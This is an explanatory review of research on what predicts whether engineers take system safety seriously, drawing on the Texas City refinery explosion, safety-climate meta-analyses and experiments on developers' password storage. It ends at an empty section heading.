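# What predicts whether an engineer takes system safety seriously in practice

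## What taking safety seriously means and how it is measured

System safety means preventing harm that arises from how people design and run a whole technical system, such as a refinery, an aircraft or a large piece of software. Engineers who know about the same hazard often respond to it very differently. Suppose two engineers are testing a chemical pump's controller the day before its release, and both see the pressure reading freeze for two seconds and then recover. One logs the anomaly and moves on. The other spends the afternoon trying to reproduce it, tells the release manager, and asks to delay the release until someone can explain the freeze.

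Taking safety seriously means behaving like the engineer who asked for the delay: looking for hazards, spending time on them, raising them, and accepting delay or cost to reduce them. This behaviour is different from holding an opinion or having knowledge. Both engineers would probably agree on a form that safety comes first, and both could explain what a frozen pressure reading might lead to. The behaviour is also separate from the outcome. The pump will most likely run fine whichever engineer prevails, and sometimes things go wrong despite the right behaviour. Engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, for example, and managers launched it anyway. The engineer doesn't have to be right either, so checking an anomaly counts even if it turns out to be harmless.

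*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) describes a causal chain in which personality and working conditions shape people's safety knowledge and motivation, which shape their behaviour, which in turn shapes the number of accidents. Any of these steps can fail. A Texas oil refinery's 2005 safety plan, dated March 15, included a warning that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months", and the refinery blew up eight days later.

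### Occupational safety and system safety

The explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, found that operators restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance had pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so when the liquid stood at 158 feet, the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, relief valves opened, and fuel shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour, close to trailers full of contractors.

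In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. This rate, the usual measure of safety, counts injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. Between 2002 and 2004, however, incidents in which material escaped from the refinery's pipes or vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year. Three workers died at the site in 2004, but deaths have little effect on such a rate because the standard American version leaves them out and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. According to the CSB, BP's executives considered intervening at the refinery but decided against it because the injury figures had improved.

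The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the disaster, distinguished two kinds of hazard that the company had conflated. Occupational safety, also called personal safety, concerns hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety, the refinery's form of system safety, concerns releases of dangerous material or energy, which can kill many people at once, including people outside the refinery. Handrails and gloves prevent many injuries but don't address process hazards such as a gauge that cannot read above nine feet. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for proof that its processes were under control.

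After the Texas City accident, some people still made the mistake of judging refinery hazards by injury rates. A union reported that 90 percent of the 51 refineries answering its survey had at least one hazardous condition of the Texas City type, such as trailers near dangerous units. According to Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, an adviser at the American Petroleum Institute replied that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole. The survey result and the injury rates can both be correct, because they concern different hazards.

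Engineers mostly affect system safety, but researchers have mostly measured occupational safety. At Texas City, BP engineers proposed in 2002 to connect the vent stack to a flare, and the company chose a cheaper option. Such a proposal is a typical engineer's contribution to safety, but it would not show up in an injury rate. Yet one model of safety behaviour that Christian and colleagues describe begins with wearing protective equipment. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010), which examines process safety incidents, is one exception. Applying most of the findings to engineers assumes that whatever leads a worker to put on gloves also leads an engineer to delay a release. This is plausible because both accept a small, certain loss now to avoid an unlikely harm later, but it could be wrong because the worker protects himself while the engineer usually protects strangers.

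What predicts whether an engineer takes safety seriously needs to be studied again at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This is because their engineers' decisions can affect very large numbers of people they will never meet, and because the industry is young and its workplace injury figures measure almost none of the danger.

### Culture, climate and behaviour

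Safety culture is the set of lasting assumptions and practices in an organization that affect risk. Safety climate is how much priority staff think safety really has at present. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, treat climate as the surface of the culture at one point in time, and complain that many studies of "culture" actually use climate questionnaires. Researchers usually measure climate because it is hard to ask people about assumptions they don't notice they hold.

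NFA's *Nordic occupational safety climate questionnaire* (2019), which the Danish research centre for the working environment distributes, includes a typical item, "Management places safety before production". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The item concerns management rather than the respondent's own feelings, so a worker who doesn't care about safety can still report accurately that the managers do. It also relates to production pressure, which is pressure from schedule, cost or competition that puts people at a disadvantage for doing safety work.

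One person's answers measure individual-level climate, and a team's average measures group-level climate if its members give similar answers. If half strongly agree and half strongly disagree, the average doesn't reflect anyone's view. Some papers call individual-level climate "psychological safety climate", which is easy to confuse with psychological safety, the shared belief that a team member can admit an error or raise a doubt without punishment or humiliation.

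Researchers divide safety behaviour into compliance and participation. Safety compliance means doing the safety tasks that the job requires, such as completing a hazard review. Safety participation means doing safety work that nobody requires, such as improving a test procedure after finding a gap in it. Safety voice means reporting a perceived hazard to someone who could act on it. Researchers often treat it as a form of participation, but it deserves its own name because it depends on a listener who may not welcome the news.

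A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Texas City vent stack had eight serious releases of flammable material that harmed no one before the release that killed people. Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour, but the operators did not report it.

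The technology industry calls related work responsible AI (RAI), which covers the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI products. RAI is broader than system safety, and a person can do a great deal of it without handling a catastrophic hazard.

### What each measure misses

The easiest way to find out how people behave is to ask them. *Job satisfaction, burnout, and safety behavior in air traffic controllers* measured safety behavior with six items, each answered on a five-point scale. Controllers who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. But people can rate themselves too favorably on every item, so consistent answers may still be inaccurate.

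In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) compared people's reports of speaking up about safety with their observed behaviour. They note that 76 percent of the research on safety voice relies on people's reports of what they did or would do. They staged a hazard in a laboratory, a walk across a wooden plank that looked too weak, and recorded whether participants spoke up. They found a consistent mismatch between what participants reported and what the researchers observed. Participants were describing a single recent event, so an engineer summing up a year of meetings will presumably report less accurately.

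In *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?*, Hjellvik and Sætrevik (2020) sent a questionnaire to about 450 employees on chemical tankers and compared the answers with the shipping company's incident records for the following twelve months. They published their predictions before collecting the records, and the model they had predicted failed. A revised model, which they built after looking at the data, did link self-reported safe behaviour to the total number of recorded events, but it needs to be tested on new data before it can count as strong evidence.

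Questionnaires can still be useful. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 Texas City refinery employees and interviewed 112 people. They found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and that some workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts. The staff were right about the refinery when its injury rate was badly misleading. People may well describe their workplace more accurately than how seriously they themselves take safety, though one refinery isn't enough to show this.

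Supervisors' ratings avoid the temptation to flatter oneself, but a supervisor sees only part of the work. When an engineer is quiet, the supervisor can't tell whether the engineer saw no hazard or saw one and kept silent. Noort and colleagues therefore argue for measuring concern separately from speaking up. A supervisor who discourages bad news is also a poor judge of whether anyone is withholding it.

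Direct observation captures behaviour as it happens, but people speak up rarely and unpredictably, so an observer may wait a long time to see it. People also act differently when they know someone is watching. Staged hazards such as the plank avoid both problems but are less realistic, since no one's career depended on how they responded to the plank.

Records such as incident reports, completed inspections and maintenance logs seem more solid. They are attractive for studying engineers because a design review or a delayed release often leaves a written trace. But they depend on people filling them in, and doing so honestly. Three of the eight earlier releases from the Texas City stack did not appear in any BP database. Staff there had also ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without carrying them out, so a count of completed checklists would have overstated compliance. Even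 honest records can be hard to interpret. Hjellvik and Sætrevik declined to predict whether better attitudes to reporting would go with more reports or fewer, because a conscientious crew might report more of the incidents it sees but also have fewer incidents.

Accident counts measure what everyone wants to prevent, but they can be incomplete. All 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors, and The Texas Tribune found that none of them appears in the federal government's annual tally for the refining industry. A bigger problem is that major accidents are rare. Suppose a careful team runs a 1 percent chance of a major accident each year and a careless team runs a 2 percent chance. The chance of a clean record after ten years is 90 percent for the careful team and 82 percent for the careless one. The careless team is twice as dangerous, but a decade of data will usually fail to show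 it. This is why Christian and colleagues treat behaviour as the more predictable target for research.

### How to read a correlation and a meta-analysis

Most findings in this field are correlations, numbers between -1 and 1 that describe how closely two measurements follow a straight-line relationship. A correlation of 1 means that both rise together exactly along a straight line, -1 means that one falls exactly along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

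If team climate and safety behaviour correlate at 0.3 and both follow a bell curve, an engineer whose team climate is better than the median has about a 60 percent chance of behaving more safely than the median, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance to about 67 percent. Differences of this size matter across a large company but are a poor basis for judging one engineer.

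Random measurement error, such as tired respondents ticking boxes half at random, makes even a strong relationship look weak. Researchers therefore often publish a corrected correlation, which estimates what they would have found with perfect instruments. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. For example, an observed correlation of 0.30 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 is divided by about 0.75, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.40. The correction deals only with random error. If the same people rate both the safety climate and their own behaviour, the more cheerful ones will tend to score both higher, which inflates the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further.

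A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. If one study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.50 and another of 450 people finds 0.20, the weighted average is 0.23, while the simple average is 0.35. Pooling reduces the random error from small samples, but it cannot correct a flaw that all the studies share, such as reliance on self-report. An average can also hide a strong relationship in some workplaces and none in others. The studies may also measure different things. Griffin and Curcuruto mention earlier reviews that counted more than fifty different themes in safety climate questionnaires.

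A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. NFA's *Safety Climate Questionnaire* page describes growing support for a causal link between safety climate and low accident rates, but Hjellvik and Sætrevik urge caution about such links. They cite a study of chemical plants that connected survey answers with accidents from the three years before the survey. A poor climate may have caused those accidents, or the accidents may have taught workers what their managers' priorities were.

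## How much depends on the person and how much on the workplace

Two engineers who respond differently to the same frozen pressure reading may differ in character, or their managers may respond differently to delays. Christian and colleagues tried to measure both influences by combining 90 studies of workplace safety from a literature search up to September 2008. Their figures are a good place to start, although few of the studies seem to have included engineers.

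One causal chain, adapted from a model by the psychologists Neal and Griffin, runs from the person and the workplace, through safety knowledge and motivation, to behaviour and accidents. The workplace factors are safety climate and leadership, and the personal factors are personality and attitudes such as job satisfaction. Safety knowledge is knowing how to do the job safely, and safety motivation is being willing to put effort into doing so. Suppose a manager thanks an engineer for delaying a release. Her colleagues conclude that a delay won't hurt their careers, so they become more willing to investigate odd readings, and one of them eventually finds a fault that would have burst a pipe.

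If the model is right, correlations should generally shrink with distance along the chain, because other causes come in at every step. A workplace can also instill knowledge and motivation, which Christian and colleagues classify under "person" because individuals have them. An engineer who knows how relief valves fail may have learned it from a good employer, so a high correlation for knowledge isn't evidence that character matters more than circumstances.

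### How large the correlations are

The table below gives the corrected correlations from Christian and colleagues, with the number of samples for each in brackets. Leadership means how a manager leads in general, such as whether staff trust her, rather than how she handles safety. Locus of control is how far people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, control what happens to them. Work pressure includes both production pressure and overload.

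| Predictor | With safety behaviour | With accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 (9) | -0.11, not significant (3) |
| Safety motivation | 0.57 (5) | -0.20 (2) |
| Group-level safety climate | 0.51 (10) | -0.39 (13) |
| Individual-level safety climate | 0.49 (31) | -0.14 (27) |
| Locus of control | 0.35 (9) | -0.26 (4) |
| Leadership | 0.31 (9) | -0.16 (7) |
| Risk taking | -0.28 (4) | 0.20, not significant (3) |
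| Job attitudes | 0.25 (4) | -0.17 (9) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 (5) | -0.26 (4) |
| Work pressure, group level | -0.35 (3) | 0.33 (3) |
| Work pressure, individual level | -0.14 (12) | 0.07 (15) |

As the model predicts, knowledge and motivation have the strongest correlations with behaviour. Climate is close behind, and conscientiousness, the tendency to be dependable and work hard toward goals, is near the bottom. For accidents, group-level climate has the strongest correlation in the table, while the correlation for knowledge, which ranked first for behaviour, is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

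The team-level figure for climate (-0.39) could be stronger than the individual-level figure (-0.14) even if a team's shared view affects an engineer no more than her own view does. Accidents are rare, so one person's record is mostly luck, while a department of 200 people may have enough accidents for a pattern to appear. Averaging also cancels out individual moods. The figure of -0.39 describes which teams have more accidents and can't be used to predict which member of a team will have one.

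The figures also allow a rough check on the model. Safety behaviour correlates with accidents at -0.31. If climate affects accidents only by changing behaviour, individual-level climate should correlate with accidents at about 0.49 times -0.31, or -0.15, and the observed figure is -0.14. The same calculation for conscientiousness gives -0.06, but the observed figure is -0.26. So conscientious people seem to avoid accidents in some way that the measures of behaviour don't capture. They may be less absent-minded. Christian and colleagues counted "cognitive failures", meaning lapses of attention or memory, as a sign of low conscientiousness. A worker who forgets what he is doing can have an accident while trying to follow every rule, and an engineer with a similar lapse might use the wrong unit in a calculation.

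Climate also correlates more strongly with voluntary safety behaviour (participation) than with required behaviour (compliance). The correlations are 0.59 and 0.48 for individual-level climate, and 0.59 and 0.40 for group-level climate. Locus of control and leadership follow the same pattern. Christian and colleagues warn that the ranges of uncertainty overlap, but the pattern makes sense, because people tend to do required tasks whatever they think of their managers. This is relevant to engineers because some of their safety work is voluntary, such as the afternoon the engineer in the pump example spent reproducing a two-second freeze.

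### What 0.49 and 0.18 mean for one engineer

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance, or spread in people's scores around the average, that two measurements have in common. For individual-level climate, 0.49 squared is 0.24, so perceived climate statistically accounts for 24 percent of the variance in safety behaviour. For conscientiousness, 0.18 squared is 0.03, or about 3 percent. Climate accounts for about seven times as much variance as conscientiousness, but leaves 76 percent unexplained.

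Suppose an engineer rates her company's safety climate higher than 90 percent of engineers rate theirs. If climate ratings and safe behavior both follow a bell curve, the best guess is that she behaves more safely than about 73 percent of engineers, with an 80 percent chance that she falls between the 31st and 96th percentiles. For an engineer who is more conscientious than 90 percent of her peers, the best guess is the 59th percentile, with an 80 percent range from the 15th to the 93rd. An employer who hired on conscientiousness alone would improve average safety behavior slightly but still hire many people who ignore problems such as a frozen gauge.

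Real predictions would be less accurate than this, because corrected correlations assume measurement without error. The uncorrected averages are 0.39 for climate and 0.15 for conscientiousness, which lowers the variance explained to 15 and 2 percent.

### Who did the rating, and who took part

In the climate studies, 92 percent of the individual-level outcome measures were self-reports. The other figures have the same weakness. In eight of the nine samples behind the 0.61 for knowledge, workers rated both how much they knew and how safely they behaved. This inflates the apparent link between the two, a problem psychologists call common-method bias.

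Christian and colleagues looked for this bias and concluded that it may not be a major concern. Their case is reasonable for accidents. Group-level safety climate correlated at -0.42 with accidents in official records and at -0.21 with accidents that workers reported themselves. At the individual level, the correlations were -0.20 and -0.13. If self-reporting had inflated the correlations, they would have been stronger for self-reported accidents. Christian and colleagues also cite a study of hazardous-waste workers whose ratings of their own safety behaviour differed little from their coworkers' and supervisors' ratings of them.

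For individual behaviour, though, they had almost nothing to compare with self-reports. Thirty samples used self-reports, and their correlations averaged 0.47. The only other sample, of 540 workers at a packaging company, gave a correlation of 0.88, which is so high that something unusual about the study probably explains it. In the plank experiment by Noort and colleagues, people's accounts of speaking up didn't match what they had done a short time before. The correlations for knowledge and motivation are therefore probably too high, though these studies don't show by how much.

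Some of the averages also rest on very few samples. The average for motivation comes from five: hairdressers, two sets of hospital staff, factory and mine workers, and oil and telecommunications workers. Its 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of averages compatible with the data) runs from 0.36 to 0.78. The average of -0.35 for group-level work pressure comes from three samples totaling 182 groups, 121 of them from a single study of a steel company. Its interval runs from -0.55 to -0.16. This is enough evidence to show that teams under more pressure tend to behave less safely, but not enough to tell whether pressure or climate is the stronger predictor.

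The relationship also varies a lot between workplaces. For individual-level climate, Christian and colleagues estimate that the true correlation is between 0.24 and 0.80 in the middle 80 percent of settings, and an engineering office could be anywhere in that range.

The list of samples does little to narrow down the answer for engineers. Only one description mentions them, and that sample of about 130 hazardous-waste workers also includes operators, electricians and plumbers. None mentions design engineers or software developers, though samples of "miscellaneous employees" may include some. Most of the research concerns people who are usually close to the hazard themselves, such as coal miners, Swedish fishermen, nurses, infantry soldiers and hotel staff.

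Workplace climate could matter more for engineers than for these groups, because much of an engineer's safety work is voluntary and climate seems to matter most for voluntary work. But personality could also matter more, because it has more room to affect behaviour where rules leave more open. Christian and colleagues give the example of a careless worker who spills a noxious chemical but escapes injury because the organization requires protective clothing. A designer who chooses which failure modes to analyse often has no similar safeguard against carelessness.

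### Whether climate prevents injuries or injuries change the climate

Researchers have often measured a group's climate after the accidents they were trying to explain, so the correlation of -0.39 between the two may not show that a good climate prevents accidents. Beus, Payne and colleagues, in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), sorted studies by which came first. The average corrected correlation was -0.24 in the 11 samples where researchers measured group-level climate before the injuries, and -0.29 in the 10 samples where the injuries came first.

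Beus and colleagues call the difference between these two figures very small and conclude that the influence runs both ways. An earlier meta-analysis found a stronger relationship when climate came first, but it mixed individual-level and group-level studies.

The -0.24 doesn't prove that climate prevents injuries, either. Suppose a plant's worn-out machinery injures people this year, the staff conclude that managers don't care about safety, and the machinery injures more people next year. A survey taken between the two years would predict the later injuries even if the staff's opinion had no effect on them. To rule this out, researchers would at least need to compare plants with similar equipment and similar injury records at the start.

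The evidence is thinner still at the individual level. Beus and colleagues found 32 samples, with about 16,000 people, in which the injuries came before the climate measurement, and only one in which they came after. That sample of 49 group leaders in manufacturing gave a correlation of -0.28. So the individual-level figure of -0.14 in the table probably reflects mostly the effect of past injuries on people's opinions of the safety climate.

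Some climate questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is, which makes the link between climate and injuries look stronger than it is. A roofer may answer that his job is dangerous whatever his managers' priorities are, and he is also more likely to have been injured. In three small group-level samples, answers about job risk correlated with past injuries at -0.47, compared with -0.29 for climate as a whole. Unreported injuries could make the link look weaker than it is, if workers hide more of them where the climate is bad. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that American workers leave up to two-thirds of injuries unreported, partly from fear of discipline.

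Of all the topics in safety climate questionnaires, staff perceptions of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries most reliably, with a correlation of -0.30 across ten samples. It was also the only topic whose relationship with injuries probably runs in the same direction in nearly every workplace. However, group-level climate predicted injuries less well in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide to a company's present risk.

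Nobody has sorted the studies of behaviour in this way, and only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues combined followed people over time. Behaviour could plausibly affect climate too. An engineer who raises hazards learns how her managers react, while a colleague who never does can go on believing they would welcome it.

### What goes with a good climate

*How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) combined 136 studies to find out which conditions accompany a good safety climate. The quality of people's working relationships was most strongly associated with it. Individual-level safety climate had a corrected correlation of 0.73 with how much trust and support people had from their supervisor and 0.68 with how well they worked with their team. The general climate of the organization, such as whether departments communicate well, came next at 0.58, followed by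 leadership at 0.48. The correlations were negative for hazardous surroundings (-0.34) and job demands (-0.23).

Personality traits had weaker correlations with perceived climate, between 0.23 and 0.25 for conscientiousness, emotional stability and locus of control. Age made no difference, and sex and length of service made little. Situational factors such as leadership and coworkers accounted for 43 percent of the variance in perceived climate, and personality traits for 12 percent.

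These two percentages concern how people see the climate, not how safely they behave, so they don't show how much safe behavior depends on the person and how much on the workplace. They also come from separate calculations, so they aren't shares of a single total. And because perceived climate is itself a description of the workplace, one would expect features of the workplace to predict it better than personality does.

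Common-method bias is a serious worry here as well. By the same method, the two measures of working relationships accounted for 82 percent of the variance in perceived climate. Whether a person gets on with her boss and her team is unlikely to predict her view of safety that closely. More likely, people who are happy at work give favourable answers to every question. He and colleagues caution that most of their studies measured everything at one time and can't establish causes.

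Still, their results fit the finding on management commitment. Leadership seemed to affect climate entirely through working relationships, which suggests that staff learn what managers want more from daily contact with them than from policies. For example, an engineer learns more about what managers want from a supervisor who asks each week what worries her about the design than from a safety poster. Experiments that changed how supervisors talk to their teams test this idea better than surveys do, and they belong with the discussion of team norms.

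### A fairer test of personality

Climate explains 24 percent of the variance and conscientiousness 3 percent, but this comparison understates personality because climate is measured with questions about safety, while conscientiousness is measured with questions about things like tidiness and persistence. Questions about safety usually predict safety behaviour better than general questions do, whether they concern the person or the workplace.

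A better comparison sets general traits against general features of the workplace. Christian and colleagues report that safety behaviour correlates at 0.31 with leadership in general, 0.35 with locus of control and -0.28 with risk taking. On this comparison, the person and the workplace are about equally correlated with safety behaviour. Safety consciousness, a safety-specific measure of the person, correlates at 0.80 with perceived climate in the data of He and colleagues. But that correlation comes from only three samples, and the two questionnaires may largely be measuring the same thing.

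*A Meta-Analysis Of Personality And Workplace Safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) analysed personality and climate together. Perceived climate accounted for most of the explained variance in safety behaviour, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) accounted for a substantial part that climate did not. Agreeableness mattered most among the traits. Agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, extraverted and neurotic people behaved less safely, and openness to experience made no difference. Narrower traits such as sensation seeking, anger and impulsiveness were also meaningfully related to safety behaviour.

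Christian and colleagues left out agreeableness because they found too few studies of it, so their figures understate how much personality as a whole can predict. The finding that agreeable people behave more safely is plausible for factory work, where they follow the rules and look out for the people nearby, but it may not hold for engineers. Engineers sometimes have to tell a release manager that the product isn't ready, and one who hates conflict might follow every procedure and still keep quiet about a frozen gauge.

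Christian and colleagues' estimate of the influence of conscientiousness also has a weakness. When they fitted the whole chain at once, climate had an effect of 0.33 on behaviour and conscientiousness an effect of 0.09, on a scale similar to that of a correlation. But they lacked safety studies linking conscientiousness to safety knowledge or motivation, so they borrowed figures for both links from research on other subjects, including a study of sales representatives. The 0.09 is therefore partly a guess, because conscientiousness may not relate to safety in the same way.

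### People choose their workplaces

People choose where they work, employers choose whom to hire, and those who don't fit in tend to leave, a process psychologists call attraction, selection and attrition. All of these comparisons overlook it by treating the person and the workplace as separate. Christian and colleagues suggest that thrill-seekers may look for dangerous jobs and, once enough of them work in the same place, create a climate in which people take more risks. A researcher who then surveyed that workplace would attribute differences in behaviour to the climate even though they began with personality.

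The same sorting can hide the influence of personality inside a company. If an aircraft manufacturer hires only careful people, its engineers will differ little in carefulness, and carefulness will barely predict which of them behaves more safely. Christian and colleagues corrected their figures for measurement error but not for this reduced variation. If conscientiousness varies half as much within a typical workplace as it does among everyone who might have taken the job, a correlation of 0.18 inside the workplace corresponds to about 0.34 in the wider group. The share of variance in safety behavior explained by conscientiousness then rises from 3 percent to 12 percent. Even under this strong assumption, conscientiousness explains half as much of the variance as perceived climate, which explains 24 percent.

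Sorting could account for more of the differences between teams. If safety-minded engineers join the teams that already take safety seriously, a team's average personality and its climate will rise together, and a survey can't separate their effects. He and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how the average personality of a team relates to its shared climate. So nobody knows how much of the 0.51 for group-level climate comes from who is in the group.

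Researchers can separate the effects of the person and the workplace by changing the workplace while the staff stay the same, or by following the same people as they move. Experiments with supervisors and with training use the first method. The second would suit engineers well because they change teams often and leave design reviews and test records behind. If an engineer who used to log anomalies without investigating them starts to investigate them after a transfer, her personality is unlikely to be the reason.

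Until someone does that study, the workplace looks like the better predictor, especially of safety work that nobody requires. Beus, Dhanani and McCord compared climate and personality directly and found that climate was the stronger predictor, and it remains so after a generous allowance for sorting within companies. The size of its advantage is much less certain, because the evidence comes largely from self-reports and hardly any of it comes from engineers. The advantage is also in predicting averages, so a manager who knows that a team has a good climate can expect more of its members to follow up on the frozen reading, but she should still expect some of them to log it and go home.

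## Role: whether safety is part of the engineer's job

The engineer who logged the frozen pressure reading and went home may have been careful and well managed, but thought that explaining the reading was the controls team's job. People seem to attend to the hazards they think they are responsible for handling. The best evidence that this applies to engineers comes from experiments that gave some software developers, but not others, a short instruction to store passwords securely.

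### When people count safety as their own job

A role definition is what a person believes their job includes, and two people with the same contract can have different role definitions. One tester may see investigating odd readings as part of testing, while another sees it as a favour to the design team.

Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras (2003), in *Climate as a moderator of the relationship between leader-member exchange*, studied what leads U.S. Army soldiers to define their role more widely. They reasoned that people repay a good boss by doing more than the job demands, and that what they do more of should depend on what the boss seems to value, which safety climate helps to show. As expected, soldiers who got on well with their leader counted more voluntary safety work as part of their job, but only where the safety climate was good. Soldiers with wider role definitions also did more of this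 work.

*In-Role Perceptions Buffer the Negative Impact of Low LMX on Helping* (Van Dyne, Kamdar and Joireman, 2008) reports a similar pattern outside safety. In two field studies, a poor relationship with the boss reduced helping less among employees who saw helping as part of their job. The link between a good relationship with the boss and speaking up was also stronger among employees who saw speaking up as part of their job.

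Surveys like these leave it unclear whether the belief that safety is part of the job comes before the behaviour or after it. A soldier who has checked other people's equipment for years may come to think of it as his job because he does it. Testing whether the role changes the behaviour requires assigning the role to some people and not to others.

### The password experiments

A website that stores its users' passwords as plain text exposes all of them to anyone who steals the database. Developers therefore "hash" each password, converting it into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse. Before hashing, they add a random "salt" to each password so that two people with the same password get different strings.

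For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to write the registration code for a social network. They told half the students the study was about secure password storage and asked them to store the passwords securely. They told the other half it was about the usability of programming frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with ready-made tools for hashing, and the rest used a framework without them.

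Seven of the ten students given the instruction hashed the passwords, compared with none of the ten who weren't. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with 40 students, reported a similar result. It reused data from 18 of the original students, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

Students who know they are in a study about frameworks might reasonably ignore security. Many of them said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019) posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. One freelancer guessed it was a study, and the researchers left him out of the main comparison. Among the others, 13 of the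 21 told to store passwords securely submitted a secure first version, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't told. Offering €200 instead of €100 made no significant difference to security, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

*Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was research. Their results were close to those of the freelancers who thought the job was real, so the students' excuse looks weak.

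The table shows the results, including those of a later experiment by Yardim and colleagues in which developers could use AI assistants. The measures differ slightly, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Participants | Measure | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students (2017) | Hashed the passwords | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 40 students (2018) | Attempted a secure solution | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
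| 42 freelancers who thought the job was real (2019) | Secure first version | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| 43 freelancers who knew it was a study (2020) | Secure solution | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |
| 40 freelancers free to use AI assistants (2026) | Hashed the passwords in the first version | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports that 36 developers with regular jobs at companies produced significantly more secure solutions than the students did, and made better technical choices than either students or freelancers. The instruction still had a significant effect among the company developers. They knew that the task was for research, because it wasn't realistic to hire company staff for such a small job without saying so, as *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) explains.

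*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 80 freelancers in four groups. The table leaves out the two groups whose instructions mentioned AI. Of the 20 freelancers told only to use an AI assistant, 2 hashed the passwords in their first version, compared with 14 of the 20 who were also told to store passwords securely. In a companion study with students, one participant asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and the answer included a recommendation to use a good hashing method. He adopted the other suggestions but not that one. These sessions took place in 2023 and 2024, and a current assistant might well write the hashing code unprompted. For this task, it would then matter less whether the developer felt responsible.

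### Competence and assignment

Many of the developers who left passwords in plain text knew how to protect them. In the first experiment, all five students who used Spring without the instruction could explain hashing in some depth afterwards, but none had hashed the passwords. During a pilot, some students went back and secured their code after reading questions about password storage in the exit survey. The fake start-up asked 18 freelancers who had stored passwords in plain text to store them securely, and 12 then hashed them. The median response time to this request was about three hours, and one freelancer, who called the change "a piece of cake", finished it in ten minutes.

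However, the instruction increased attempts at security much more than it increased success. Several of the 13 "secure" freelancers used MD5, an old hash function against which attackers can now test guesses extremely quickly. Only 5 of 21 solutions with the instruction and 2 of 21 without it met industry standards, meaning they scored at least 6 on the researchers' 7-point scale. A gap that small could easily be chance. Eight freelancers in the whole sample used Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can reverse, and one of them said it was "very tough to decrypt".

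In an experiment with 138 developers, *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that writing a specification before the code improved password security only slightly. Developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice.

Good tools can partly make up for missing knowledge. One student in the 2017 experiment couldn't explain hashing or salting correctly but scored 6 points, because he had the instruction and Spring did the difficult part for him. So the assignment seems mostly to determine whether a developer deals with the hazard at all, while knowledge and tools determine how well. An employer who wants secure software needs to provide both, but the assignment is much cheaper than the knowledge and tools.

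The instruction both reminded developers that passwords need protecting and made protecting them part of the job. The experiments don't separate these effects, but the interviews suggest that both mattered. One student said he hadn't noticed that he should store the passwords securely. Another knew it was good practice but left it out because the task didn't mention it. A reminder would be enough for the first student, but the second needed an explicit request.

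Developers' accounts of what they would do are not reliable. In the experiment by Yardim and colleagues, 31 of the 40 freelancers who were given the security instruction said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. Only 4 of the 20 who were given no instruction stored them securely in their first version.

Password storage is also an unusually easy case because the hazard is well known and the remedy is standard, so a single sentence is enough to assign the work. System safety includes many hazards that nobody has thought of yet, and an instruction to prevent those can't be expected to bring the same improvement. For such hazards, an engineer's general sense of what the job covers probably matters more than any particular instruction. The experiments also concern security, where the danger comes from an attacker, and a developer might feel differently about a fault that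 could injure someone.

### Position and the perception of risk

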